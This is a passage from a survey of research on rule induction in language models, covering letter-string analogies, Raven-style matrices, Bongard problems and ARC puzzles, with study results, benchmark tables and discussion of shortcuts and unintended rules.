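Yet when Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart. These results are compatible because the two tasks require different steps. To name the letter after *t*, a model can find *t* in the list and copy the letter that follows, as an induction head does. To work out how *t* became *n*, it has to find both letters and compare their positions. Solving the analogy requires both recognizing "next" in an example and applying it, and GPT-4 could apply it when asked but often couldn't recognize it.

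The disagreement is then about whether recognizing the relation is part of the reasoning. Webb and colleagues treat it as a separate skill, and a lack of it as an obstacle like the infants' poor control of their hands in Firestone's example. Lewis and Mitchell see recognizing that *n* is the next letter as the abstraction that the puzzle tests.

In the experiment with code, GPT-4 found and applied the rule once the letters were converted to numbers. But few sequences are more familiar than the whole numbers, so this is weak evidence that it could find a rule in unfamiliar material. Webb and colleagues answer that GPT-4 chose the conversion itself, and that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. That is a fair defence of GPT-4 used with code, but it doesn't support the original claim, which was about the model alone.

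### Children and unfamiliar symbols

If the altered problems required difficult counting, young children should struggle with them too. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Each was given five short problems, such as *ab* → *ac*, *gh* → ?, in each of three alphabets, with the same rules in the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of keyboard symbols. The children were told that the Greek letters and symbols were a secret code.

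| Learner | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the models did about as well as the children or better in the ordinary alphabet, and Gemma was close behind. With symbols, every model scored well below the children, whose accuracy did not fall. The models also copied the new letter literally in 5% to 21% of their answers, which people never did.

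Stevenson and colleagues then tested the rules one at a time. The models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, which doesn't depend on the order. They had much more trouble giving the previous item or the one two places on when the items were symbols. When asked directly, Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring items about equally well in all three alphabets, so failure to learn the new order doesn't explain its drop on the analogies.

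Stevenson and colleagues limited each of the models' answers to ten tokens, so the models couldn't work through the list in writing, while people could look back at it as often as they liked. This put the models at a disadvantage, but their instructions included a helpful solved example that people didn't get.

Studies of the models' internals suggest a possible reason for the pattern. Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70B has a mechanism for roles such as "same as the first", which is enough for repetition, but "next" may be different. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for a common internal representation of "next" across several tasks in Llama-3.1 70B and did not find one. The model's accuracy also fell as the alphabet became less familiar. These results don't prove that the model lacks the concept, because differences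 between the tasks, such as whether the prompt listed the alphabet, might explain why no common representation was found.

Models can struggle with "previous letter" problems even in the ordinary alphabet, perhaps because text almost always lists letters forwards. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small open models mostly solved "next letter" problems after two examples but did worse on "previous letter" ones. For a change like *bcd* → *acd*, one of them, a Gemma model, always got the final, unchanged letter right but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time.

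### Where the dispute stands

These results do not support a claim about language models in general. Lewis and Mitchell narrowed the title of their longer study from "large language models" to "GPT models" by the time it came out in a journal as *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025). They left reasoning models for later work, and Stevenson and colleagues didn't test any either. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still discusses altered alphabets using the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

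Those scores are weak evidence about the leading models of December 2026. A reasoning model can copy out the shuffled alphabet and number its letters before answering, so it would probably solve most of the simple problems even without running code. That result would show that unfamiliar alphabets are no longer an obstacle, but it would not settle Webb's disagreement with Lewis and Mitchell, because numbering the letters in writing is the same method GPT-4 used with code. To test their disagreement, an experimenter would need to check whether the model can tell which item comes next in a new list without first numbering the items.

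## Raven's matrices and Bongard problems

Psychologists also test rule induction with pictures. The best-known picture test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, dates from the 1930s, when the British psychologist John Raven was studying the causes of intellectual disability with the geneticist Lionel Penrose. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, explain that he had to test parents and children in homes, schools and noisy workplaces, and that some of them could not read. He therefore used items without words. Each item shows a grid of panels, usually three by three, with the last panel missing, and the person picks the missing panel from six or eight choices. Here is an example, with the panels described in words:

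| Row | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large white circle | Large grey square | Large black triangle |
| 2 | Small white square | Small grey triangle | Small black circle |
| 3 | Medium white triangle | Medium grey circle | ? |

The missing panel is a medium black square. Along each row, the size stays the same and the colour gets darker, and every row has one circle, one square and one triangle.

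In *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell found five types of rule in the advanced version of Raven's test:

- A value stays constant along the row, like size in the example.
- A value goes up or down in steps, like colour.
- Each of three values appears once in every row, like shape.
- The third panel combines the figures in the first two, or removes the figures of one from the other.
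- A figure appears in two panels of each row and is missing from the remaining one.

Carpenter, Just and Shell also asked why items with several rules are harder. They tracked students' eye movements and had some of them think aloud. The students mostly compared neighbouring panels, found one rule, and then looked for the next. With several rules, they had to remember the ones they had already found, keep track of which features were still unexplained, and put everything together at the end. The researchers attributed much of the difficulty to the demands this placed on working memory. To test the idea, they wrote two programs. The simpler one performed like a typical student in their sample, while the other, which could manage its goals and find more abstract rules, performed like the best students.

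If hard items also test how well people remember the rules they have already found, a person can fail one without being poor at finding rules. A language model that writes down each rule as it finds it has much less to remember, so the same item may test something different in a model.

### Matrices by the million

There are only about 100 original Raven items, far too few to train a neural network. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, wrote a program that generates them, and used it to produce 1.2 million training items and 200,000 test items. They called the collection PGM, for Procedurally Generated Matrices. The program works in four steps:

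1. It picks between one and four triples. Each triple combines a relation, a kind of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute, as in "progression, shape, colour". There are 29 possible triples.
2. It picks values that obey those relations, such as three greys that get darker along the row.
3. It fills in the remaining attributes, either with one constant value or with random values as a distraction.
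4. It draws the panels.

The program builds each item from specified rules, so Barrett and colleagues could control how the test differed from the training. They made eight versions, including one in which shapes never followed a colour rule in training but always did in the test. The table gives results for their best network, which compares panels in pairs. Random guessing among the eight choices would be correct 12.5% of the time.

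| What was new in the test | Items like the training ones | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular items | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Sizes and colours between the familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Some pairs of attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Some pairs of triples | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Seven of the triples | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
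| Sizes and colours outside the familiar range | 69.3% | 17.2% |

The network did fairly well with values that fell between those used in training. When training used the lower half of the range and the test used the upper half, its accuracy dropped from 69.3% to 17.2%, although the rules were the same. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to perceive the new values properly. That can't fully explain its other failures, though. Its training included all the shapes and colours but no colour rules for shapes, and it did no better than guessing when tested on those rules. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who could apply a rule to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to apply it to shapes.

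They also trained the network to report which relations, objects and attributes each item used. This raised its accuracy on ordinary test items to 76.9%, and on new pairs of triples from 41.9% to 56.3%. On items with values outside the range used in training, it still scored only 15.5%. Learning to name the parts of a rule evidently helped the network recombine them but didn't help it apply them to values outside that range.

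Barrett and colleagues gave no formal human baseline for PGM, because people come to such a test without training, while the network was trained on over a million examples. In informal trials, people with extensive practice could score above 80%, but newcomers often struggled. Yang and Kunda see this dependence on practice as a flaw in PGM as an intelligence test, since Raven wanted to measure how well people handle unfamiliar problems.

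### The answer was in the choices

In 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues released another large collection, RAVEN, with more varied layouts. Its seven layouts include one shape in the centre of a panel, up to nine in a grid, and one shape inside another. Rules always run along the rows and cover the number or position of the shapes and their type, size and colour. Unlike PGM, the standard version doesn't hold back any rules or values for the test.

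The weakness of RAVEN was in its wrong answers. The program made each one by changing a single attribute of the right answer. There was a good reason for this, because it forces a solver to find every rule. Suppose the example above came with four choices:

| Choice | Size | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | medium | black | circle |
| B | large | black | square |
| C | medium | black | square |
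| D | medium | grey | square |
| **Most common value** | **medium** | **black** | **square** |

Someone who has worked out the size and colour but not the shape can't decide between A and C. But each wrong answer differs from the right one in only one value, so the right values are in the majority. Three of the four choices are medium, three are black and three are square. A solver can therefore find the medium black square without looking at the matrix, by taking the most common value in each column.

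Neural networks learned this shortcut on their own. Yang and Kunda report that two research groups trained networks on only the answer choices from the original RAVEN and got accuracies from just over 70% to more than 90%. Some of these networks scored higher than other networks that were given the whole item. On PGM, a network given only the choices scored 22.4%. A high score on the original RAVEN is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned any of Carpenter's rules.

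Both groups kept the matrices and replaced the choices. For I-RAVEN (the I stands for "impartial"), Sheng Hu and colleagues picked three attributes, added one wrong value for each, and offered every combination. In the example, the eight choices combine medium or large, black or grey, and square or circle. Each value appears in four choices, so voting on any attribute gives a tie. The other group built the choices for RAVEN-FAIR one at a time, changing an attribute of any choice already on the list, so the right answer needn't be at the centre. Networks that saw only the choices scored below 20% on the repaired sets.

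### Matrices as numbers

A language model that can't process images needs the panels as text. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replaced the drawings with numbers in their digit matrices, on which GPT-3 did well. If the three digits stand for size, colour and shape, the last row of the example could become (2, 1, 6), (2, 2, 4) and a blank. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) says that this conversion "arguably" keeps the reasoning the pictures require.

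Gendron, Bao and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*. They turned items from RAVEN itself into text and found that models up to GPT-4 did poorly on these and other abstract puzzles. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers ask the question. In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 scored 74.8% on I-RAVEN when asked about all the attributes together and 93.2% when asked about one at a time. Splitting up the question reduces the bookkeeping that Carpenter, Just and Shell thought made these items hard.

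Camposampiero and colleagues worried that I-RAVEN was too easy and that its public answers might end up in models' training data. Their new set, I-RAVEN-X, keeps I-RAVEN's balanced answer choices but has rows of up to ten panels instead of three, and values up to 1,000. In its hardest form, each panel also has ten irrelevant attributes, and values are given as probability distributions to imitate imperfect vision. For example, instead of 917, a model might read 916 with probability 0.21, 917 with 0.53 and 918 with 0.26.

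| Model | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X | I-RAVEN-X, hardest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 21 queries per item | 93.2% | 76.6% | not tested |
| o3-mini, one query | 86.6% | 81.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, one query | 80.6% | 82.8% | 23.2% |

The reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, handled the longer rows and larger numbers well overall but were weakest on rules that add or subtract along the row. R1 picked the right value for 65.8% of the attributes that followed such a rule. Guessing would have got about 50%, because half the choices in a balanced set have the right value for any given attribute.

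The collapse in the last column is odd, because the uncertainty is easy to remove. The true value always has more than half the probability, so a solver could keep only the most likely value each time and solve the plain puzzle. With uncertain values but no irrelevant attributes, o3-mini still scored 75.6% and R1 63.0%. With irrelevant attributes alone, o3-mini scored 69.8% and R1 77.0%. Their scores fell close to chance only when the two were combined. Some of o3-mini's failures may come from reaching the 25,000-token limit, since it wrote over 18,000 tokens per item on average. R1 wrote only about 7,000, so the limit doesn't explain its drop.

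### Matrices as images

Newer models can take the panels as images, but they do badly on them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models on 140 items from the original RAVEN, presented as images, with 20 items for each layout. Average accuracy across the layouts was 49% for Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL, 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for OpenAI's GPT-5. People get more than 80%.

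The answer choices in these items were still flawed. A model that could read the size, colour and shape of the eight small drawings could have found most of the answers without knowing the rules, by picking the drawing with the most common features. The low scores suggest that the models couldn't read the drawings reliably, or at least didn't detect this pattern among the choices. Haznitrama and colleagues found models whose written reasoning described visual features that weren't in the drawings. They also found models choosing elaborate rules about symmetry over simple ones.

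Results on the single-shape layout can be roughly compared with results on text, because Camposampiero and colleagues used only that layout for I-RAVEN. Given the matrices as numbers, o3-mini solved 86.6% of the items. Its successor o4-mini, given images, solved 5 of 20. The items and answer choices differ, and 20 is a small sample, but these differences can't explain so large a gap, so the main obstacle for matrices like these seems to be perceiving the images.

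Haznitrama and colleagues also wrote new text items with rules about strings of characters, such as how many vowels they contain. GPT-5 got 54% right when choosing among eight answers, and nine people averaged 43%. Because these items don't describe the drawings, they can't show how much the models' scores fell from having to interpret images. The results do show that the models weren't simply bad at grids with rules.

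These appear to be the newest published results on Raven-style images, and all are for models older than the leading ones of December 2026.

### Six pictures on each side

The answer choices in a Raven item show the solver which features vary, and the machine versions use the same few attributes every time. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard designed puzzles that provide neither of these clues. His book *Pattern Recognition*, published in English in 1970, has 100 of them. Each has six simple black-and-white drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state a rule that separates the two sides.

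Some Bongard problems have rules that are easy to put into words, such as triangles on the left and quadrilaterals on the right. Others depend on features that are hard to anticipate. In problem 19, every drawing is a blob with a narrow neck in the middle, and the necks are horizontal on one side and vertical on the other. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, see the need to come up with new visual features for each problem as central to the task.

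Having to state the rule also makes Bongard problems harder because there are no answer choices to narrow down, and a guess will almost never be right. On a Raven item, a guess is right one time in eight, and someone who has worked out half the rules can eliminate some of the choices. Bongard answers are also harder to mark, since more than one rule may separate the drawings and somebody has to judge whether an unexpected answer works.

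Partly for this reason, many machine versions have dropped the demand. Bongard-LOGO (2020), for example, generates thousands of similar problems in which the solver decides which side a new drawing belongs on. Each problem has a clear right answer, but a solver can be right half the time by guessing. Stefan Depeweg and colleagues instead gave a program a small language for describing shapes and had it search for probable rules, much as Goodman's model did for categories. On 35 of the original problems, its best rules agreed reasonably well with Bongard's. But a fixed visual language, like a fixed list of logical parts, limits the rules a program can find. If the language has no word for "neck", for example, the program can't solve problem 19.

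### Supplying the rules

Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave the original 100 problems to eight vision-language models, which accept both images and text. A model had to state a rule for each side, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers then made the task easier by listing the rules for all 100 problems and asking the model to pick the right one. Finally they cut the list to ten. The table shows how many problems some of the models solved, averaged over three attempts:

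| Model | No rules supplied | 100 rules supplied | 10 rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |
| Guessing | about 0 | 1 | 10 |

The full list of rules helped o1 somewhat and did not help GPT-4o or Qwen2-VL, which suggests that the models lacked more than the right idea. Every model improved sharply when given only ten rules, but a short list is easier to narrow down by elimination. A model that detects no spirals can cross out the rule about spirals, and may reach the right answer without understanding it. Wüst and colleagues also doubt that these scores show real understanding.

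Twenty people recruited online also worked through 99 of the problems in three sessions of about half an hour, which left them less than a minute for each. They solved about 47 on average, and the best solved 68. o1 was not far behind a typical person working at this speed, but it solved different problems. It failed on 31 problems that more than half the people solved, and it solved 16 that most people didn't. It did better than people on named geometrical ideas such as convex and concave, perhaps because some of the participants didn't know them. All the models did poorly on spatial relations, solving fewer than a quarter of those problems. Nearly every problem was solved by at least one person, but 34 were not solved by any model.

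### Seeing or reasoning?

To find out where the models went wrong, Wüst and colleagues gave them the rule and asked which side's description fitted each drawing. Some mistakes were plainly visual. In one problem, spirals turn clockwise on one side and anticlockwise on the other, and Claude and GPT-4o called almost all of them clockwise. Even the best model on this test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, placed all twelve drawings correctly for only 30 problems. Wüst and colleagues concluded that perception was a key part of the models' difficulty.

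The figure of 30 understates how well the models did, because one misplaced drawing fails the whole problem. A model that places each drawing correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get all twelve right in only 28% of problems. Langenfeld and colleagues scored individual drawings instead. They gave the models the rule and ten labelled drawings, then asked which side the remaining two belonged on. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude still put about one drawing in six on the wrong side, even though it had been given the rule.

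But errors in perceiving the drawings don't explain every failure. When Wüst and colleagues asked o1 only to suggest possible rules, its suggestions included the right one for 72 problems, though it had solved only 44 (counting problems it got right in at least two of three attempts). On many problems, it could evidently produce the right rule but didn't choose it. Of the 44 problems it solved, it also suggested the right rule and placed every drawing correctly on only 14. A solver that had found the rules by checking them against the drawings should have passed all three tests much more often.

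One explanation is that o1 guessed a likely rule from the overall look of the problem. Another is that it had memorized the answer, since the problems and their solutions have been public for decades. Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorization by swapping the two sides, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. But they used the task that gives the model the rule, so models may still rely on memorization when they have to produce the rule themselves.

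If o1 often had the right rule and failed to choose it, better checking should help. Langenfeld and colleagues built a system to do this, similar to the propose-and-check methods for list functions. A model suggests twelve rules for a problem, then writes programs that try to sort the drawings by each rule. Many rules need a cut-off, such as how long and thin a shape must be to count as "elongated", so the system adjusts the cut-offs until the program fits the labelled drawings as well as possible. When no program works well enough, the model judges the drawings itself. The system raised the number of problems solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44 to 51, just above the human average, and by GPT-4o from 24 to 31.

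In one problem the system still missed, triangles lie on the inner side of a curve in some drawings and on the outer side in others. The models had done well on earlier problems about triangles and about concave shapes, but here the system never proposed a rule that combined the two ideas. In another, a triangle partly covers a circle in some drawings and the circle partly covers the triangle in others, and the models seem to have had trouble seeing which was on top. Newer models may have overcome either difficulty, but there appear to be no published scores on the original problems for any model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

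Giving the models text was a reasonable way to separate the two kinds of failure on Raven's matrices, but it works less well for Bongard problems. A list of sizes, colours and shapes spares the solver of a matrix from deciding which features matter, but the solver still has to find the rules. In a Bongard problem, deciding which features matter is most of the difficulty. Describing the drawings in problem 19 as "a blob with a horizontal neck" and "a blob with a vertical neck" gives away the answer, and leaving out the necks makes the problem impossible. Puzzles made of coloured grid cells, such as those in ARC, can be put into text without choosing what to mention, and models have done better with text than with images on those too.

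## ARC grid puzzles and the rules behind right answers

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new test grid. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, so a guess has almost no chance of being right.

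People see coloured squares. Language models usually get numbers, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, written with one digit for each cell:

```
First example     Second example     Test
110     000       220     000        440
000     000       000     000        000
333  →  333       440  →  440        110  →  ?
000     000       000     000        000
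220     000       110     000        330
```

One way to solve it is this:

1. Treat touching cells of the same colour as one object. Every grid on the left of an arrow then has three bars on a black background, and in both examples only one bar remains afterwards.
2. Look for what the remaining bars have in common. One is green and the other yellow, so the rule isn't about a particular colour. The green bar is the longest in its grid but the yellow one isn't, so the rule isn't "keep the longest" either.
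3. Both remaining bars had one bar above them and one below. The rule could be "remove the top and bottom objects".
4. In the test grid, this removes the yellow and green bars and leaves the blue one.

This solution depends on the assumptions that touching cells of the same colour belong together and that a rule might involve "top" and "bottom". Chollet calls such assumptions core-knowledge priors. They cover objects, number, simple geometry and spatial relations, and he tried to keep them as close as possible to what people are born with.

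He spelled them out because of how he defines intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced ARC, argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, since a designer can produce almost any level of skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. By this definition, a program that solves 80% of the puzzles after practising on a million similar ones is less intelligent than one that reaches the same score after practising on ten.

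In the H-ARC study, LeGris and colleagues collected attempts at ARC puzzles from about 1,700 people. Participants averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, which Beger and colleagues describe as somewhat easier than the private ones. LeGris and colleagues also collected participants' descriptions of the rules and found that people used ideas about objects, geometry and number, as Chollet had assumed.

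### From 54% to 91%

ARC Prize, an organization Chollet co-founded, runs yearly competitions on puzzles it keeps private, with a target score of 85%. In 2025 it moved to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, and the original is now called ARC-AGI-1.

| Date | Solver | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1 | about 54% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3-preview, low effort | ARC-AGI-1 | 76% |
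| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3-preview, high effort | ARC-AGI-1 | 88% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The o3-preview results come from a different set of 100 unpublished puzzles than the 2024 winner's, and o3-preview did not compete. The fall to 24.03% reflects harder puzzles. A human study in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that people without training can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

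ARC Prize announced the latest result on 4 December (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score for Chen. ARC Prize's rules limit how much computing an entry may use (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*), and the winning systems can run offline, so they didn't depend on the largest commercial models.

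### How the solvers work

The oldest approach is program search. A programmer writes a list of grid operations, such as "find the objects" and "recolour", and a computer looks for a combination that turns every example input into its output. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which works this way without a neural network. It selects for programs that compress the examples, balancing their length against their errors much as Goodman's model did for categories. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won in 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

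The winning systems of 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time training, which means they adjusted their weights for each puzzle as well as taking its examples as input. Three examples are too few to train on, so the usual practice is to make variants by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, train briefly on those, and then answer. Swapping colours also discourages some bad rules. For example, a network trained on many recoloured versions of the three-bar puzzle can't rely on yellow having a higher number than blue.

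ARC Prize (2025) describes an extreme case, CompressARC, which has only 76,000 adjustable weights (large language models have billions). For each puzzle, it starts from random weights, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and then answers it. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles this way. The score is low, but it is among the more interesting results by Chollet's definition because the network had no training before each puzzle.

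By late 2025 the most successful addition to commercial models was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it, and uses the errors to improve it. It repeats the propose-and-check method that Wang and colleagues used for list functions, but for more rounds. The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro. Its software has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, corrects its errors and combines several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. ARC Prize reports that this raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30.

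Reasoning models already do something similar in writing, which ARC Prize also counts as refinement. The amount varies widely. On one puzzle that both solved, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning, and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version with more thinking time, wrote 138,000.

Coding agents extend the loop because they can keep files, run their own tests and decide what to try next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents work on a puzzle separately, each writing and testing programs, while another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system runs on an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, without internet access, and scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder attributes this result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component. He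 also built a related system that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions.

### Practice with the format

Keeping test puzzles private stops a model from memorizing the answers, but not from being trained on the hundreds of similar public puzzles. ARC Prize found a sign of this when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The instructions mentioned grids of numbers but not ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

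ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It believes models have overfitted to both versions of the benchmark, meaning they have become better at these puzzles than their general ability would explain. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose or how much it had helped.

Beger and colleagues made a rough attempt to measure the effect. They replaced the ten digits with symbols, so that 0 became "!" and 1 became "?", and tested GPT-5.2 twice on each public evaluation set. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Because the digits were arbitrary, the change should not have affected a solver that had found the rules.

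This was a preliminary test of one model at medium effort, and some of the drop may simply have come from the symbols making the background harder to recognize, since in many kinds of text a 0 suggests an empty cell and an exclamation mark doesn't. Familiarity with the digits seems to have helped, but GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score without them.

### The rules behind the grids

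The ARC scores count correct grids, regardless of the rule used to produce them. In the October 2026 revision of their study, Beger and colleagues also asked models to state the rule. They used ConceptARC, a puzzle set that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell designed in 2023 to be easy for people. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test grids.

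The models were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models from 2025. Each model received the items either as numbers or as images, and in some runs it could write and run Python code. The human results come from the earlier ConceptARC study, whose participants saw images, drew their answers and described their rules. The table gives the percentage of grids that were correct on the first attempt, with the models set to medium reasoning effort.

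| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73.0% | |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude was closer to human performance than the table suggests, because it often gave the right grid in the wrong format, for example with extra brackets. Accepting those answers raises its score on text from 60.2% to 72.5%.

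Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. Four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs agreed on 84.8% of them on average.

One ConceptARC item has the same intended rule as the three-bar puzzle, "remove the top and bottom objects". Claude stated it correctly. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, smallest first, settle ties by colour number, lowest first, and remove the first two. In the three-bar puzzle, Gemini's rule would work like this:

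- **First example:** The blue and red bars have two cells and the green bar has three. The rule removes blue and red, which is right.
- **Second example:** All three bars have two cells, so the colour numbers decide. Blue is 1, red is 2 and yellow is 4. The rule removes blue and red, which is right again.
- **Test:** The bars are again equal in size. Blue is 1, green is 3 and yellow is 4, so the rule removes blue and green. It keeps the yellow bar at the top instead of the blue one in the middle.

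Gemini's answer to the real item was wrong too. Nobody looking at colours would think of this rule, because yellow isn't "more" than blue. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which didn't fit all of the item's examples. In the three-bar puzzle, o3's rule would fit the first example but delete everything in the second.

Unintended rules often led to right grids, however. The table covers only items with a right grid, from the runs with text and Python:

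| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| People, classified rules only | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | |

In the run without Python, where o3 scored 77.1%, the figures for its right grids were 68.4% intended, 22.4% unintended and 9.2% incorrect. (An incorrect rule can produce a right grid if it fails on one of the examples but happens to work on the test.)

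Beger and colleagues conclude that people find the intended idea considerably more often. That is probably true, but the size of the gap is uncertain because some participants wrote no rule, or one too unclear to classify. If all of them had been using unintended rules, the human total for unintended and incorrect rules would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. This is unlikely, since someone who writes a vague description may well have the right idea. The comparison also leaves out people's wrong answers, because the earlier study kept no rules for them.

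People also saw the puzzles as pictures, while the models saw them as digits. People given digits might also start sorting by them, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that a high score on text shows humanlike abstraction. Their results do weaken that claim, regardless of how people would have done with digits.

Scoring the stated rules also changes how the models compare. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the items, with text input and no Python. o3 got 74.3% of the grids right and Claude 61.1%, but o3 stated the intended rule 59.9% of the time and Claude 59.0%. o3's lead in accuracy therefore came partly from unintended rules that worked and partly from carrying out rules more reliably and in the requested format, not from finding the intended rule more often.

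The rules were also unstable across repeated runs. For each model, only a little over half of the items got the same classification in all three runs. The percentages therefore describe tendencies and don't justify saying that a model "uses" a certain rule for a certain puzzle.

### Did the models follow the rules they stated?

A stated rule is informative only if it is related to the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid, right or wrong, was what the stated rule would produce. When the puzzles were presented as text, the grid matched the rule for 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. Including wrong grids makes this evidence more convincing, because a model that made up its rule afterwards would have had to find one that produced the same mistake.

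But as with GPT-4's rules for "wudsy", the agreement doesn't show how the models found their answers. A model could have tried several rules while reasoning, settled on a grid and then written down whichever rule was easiest to state.

Some unintended rules use the colour numbers, as Gemini's did, and others use a measurement that happens to correlate with the concept. In one puzzle, coloured shapes overlap like sheets of paper, and the solver has to find the bottom one. Claude's rule was to pick the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This works because the other shapes hide part of the bottom one. It would fail if the top shape were a thin cross, which has a low density even when nothing covers it. For this group of puzzles, about 71% of the models' correct rules with text were unintended.

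People's rules also mentioned shapes, lines and squares more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and values less often. Beger and colleagues chose which words to count after reading the rules, so this comparison is only suggestive. It also doesn't show whether a working rule about cells is a mistake or just a different way of seeing the puzzle.

### Right rules with wrong grids

With images, the relation between rules and answers was reversed. The models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid:

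| Model, images with Python | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
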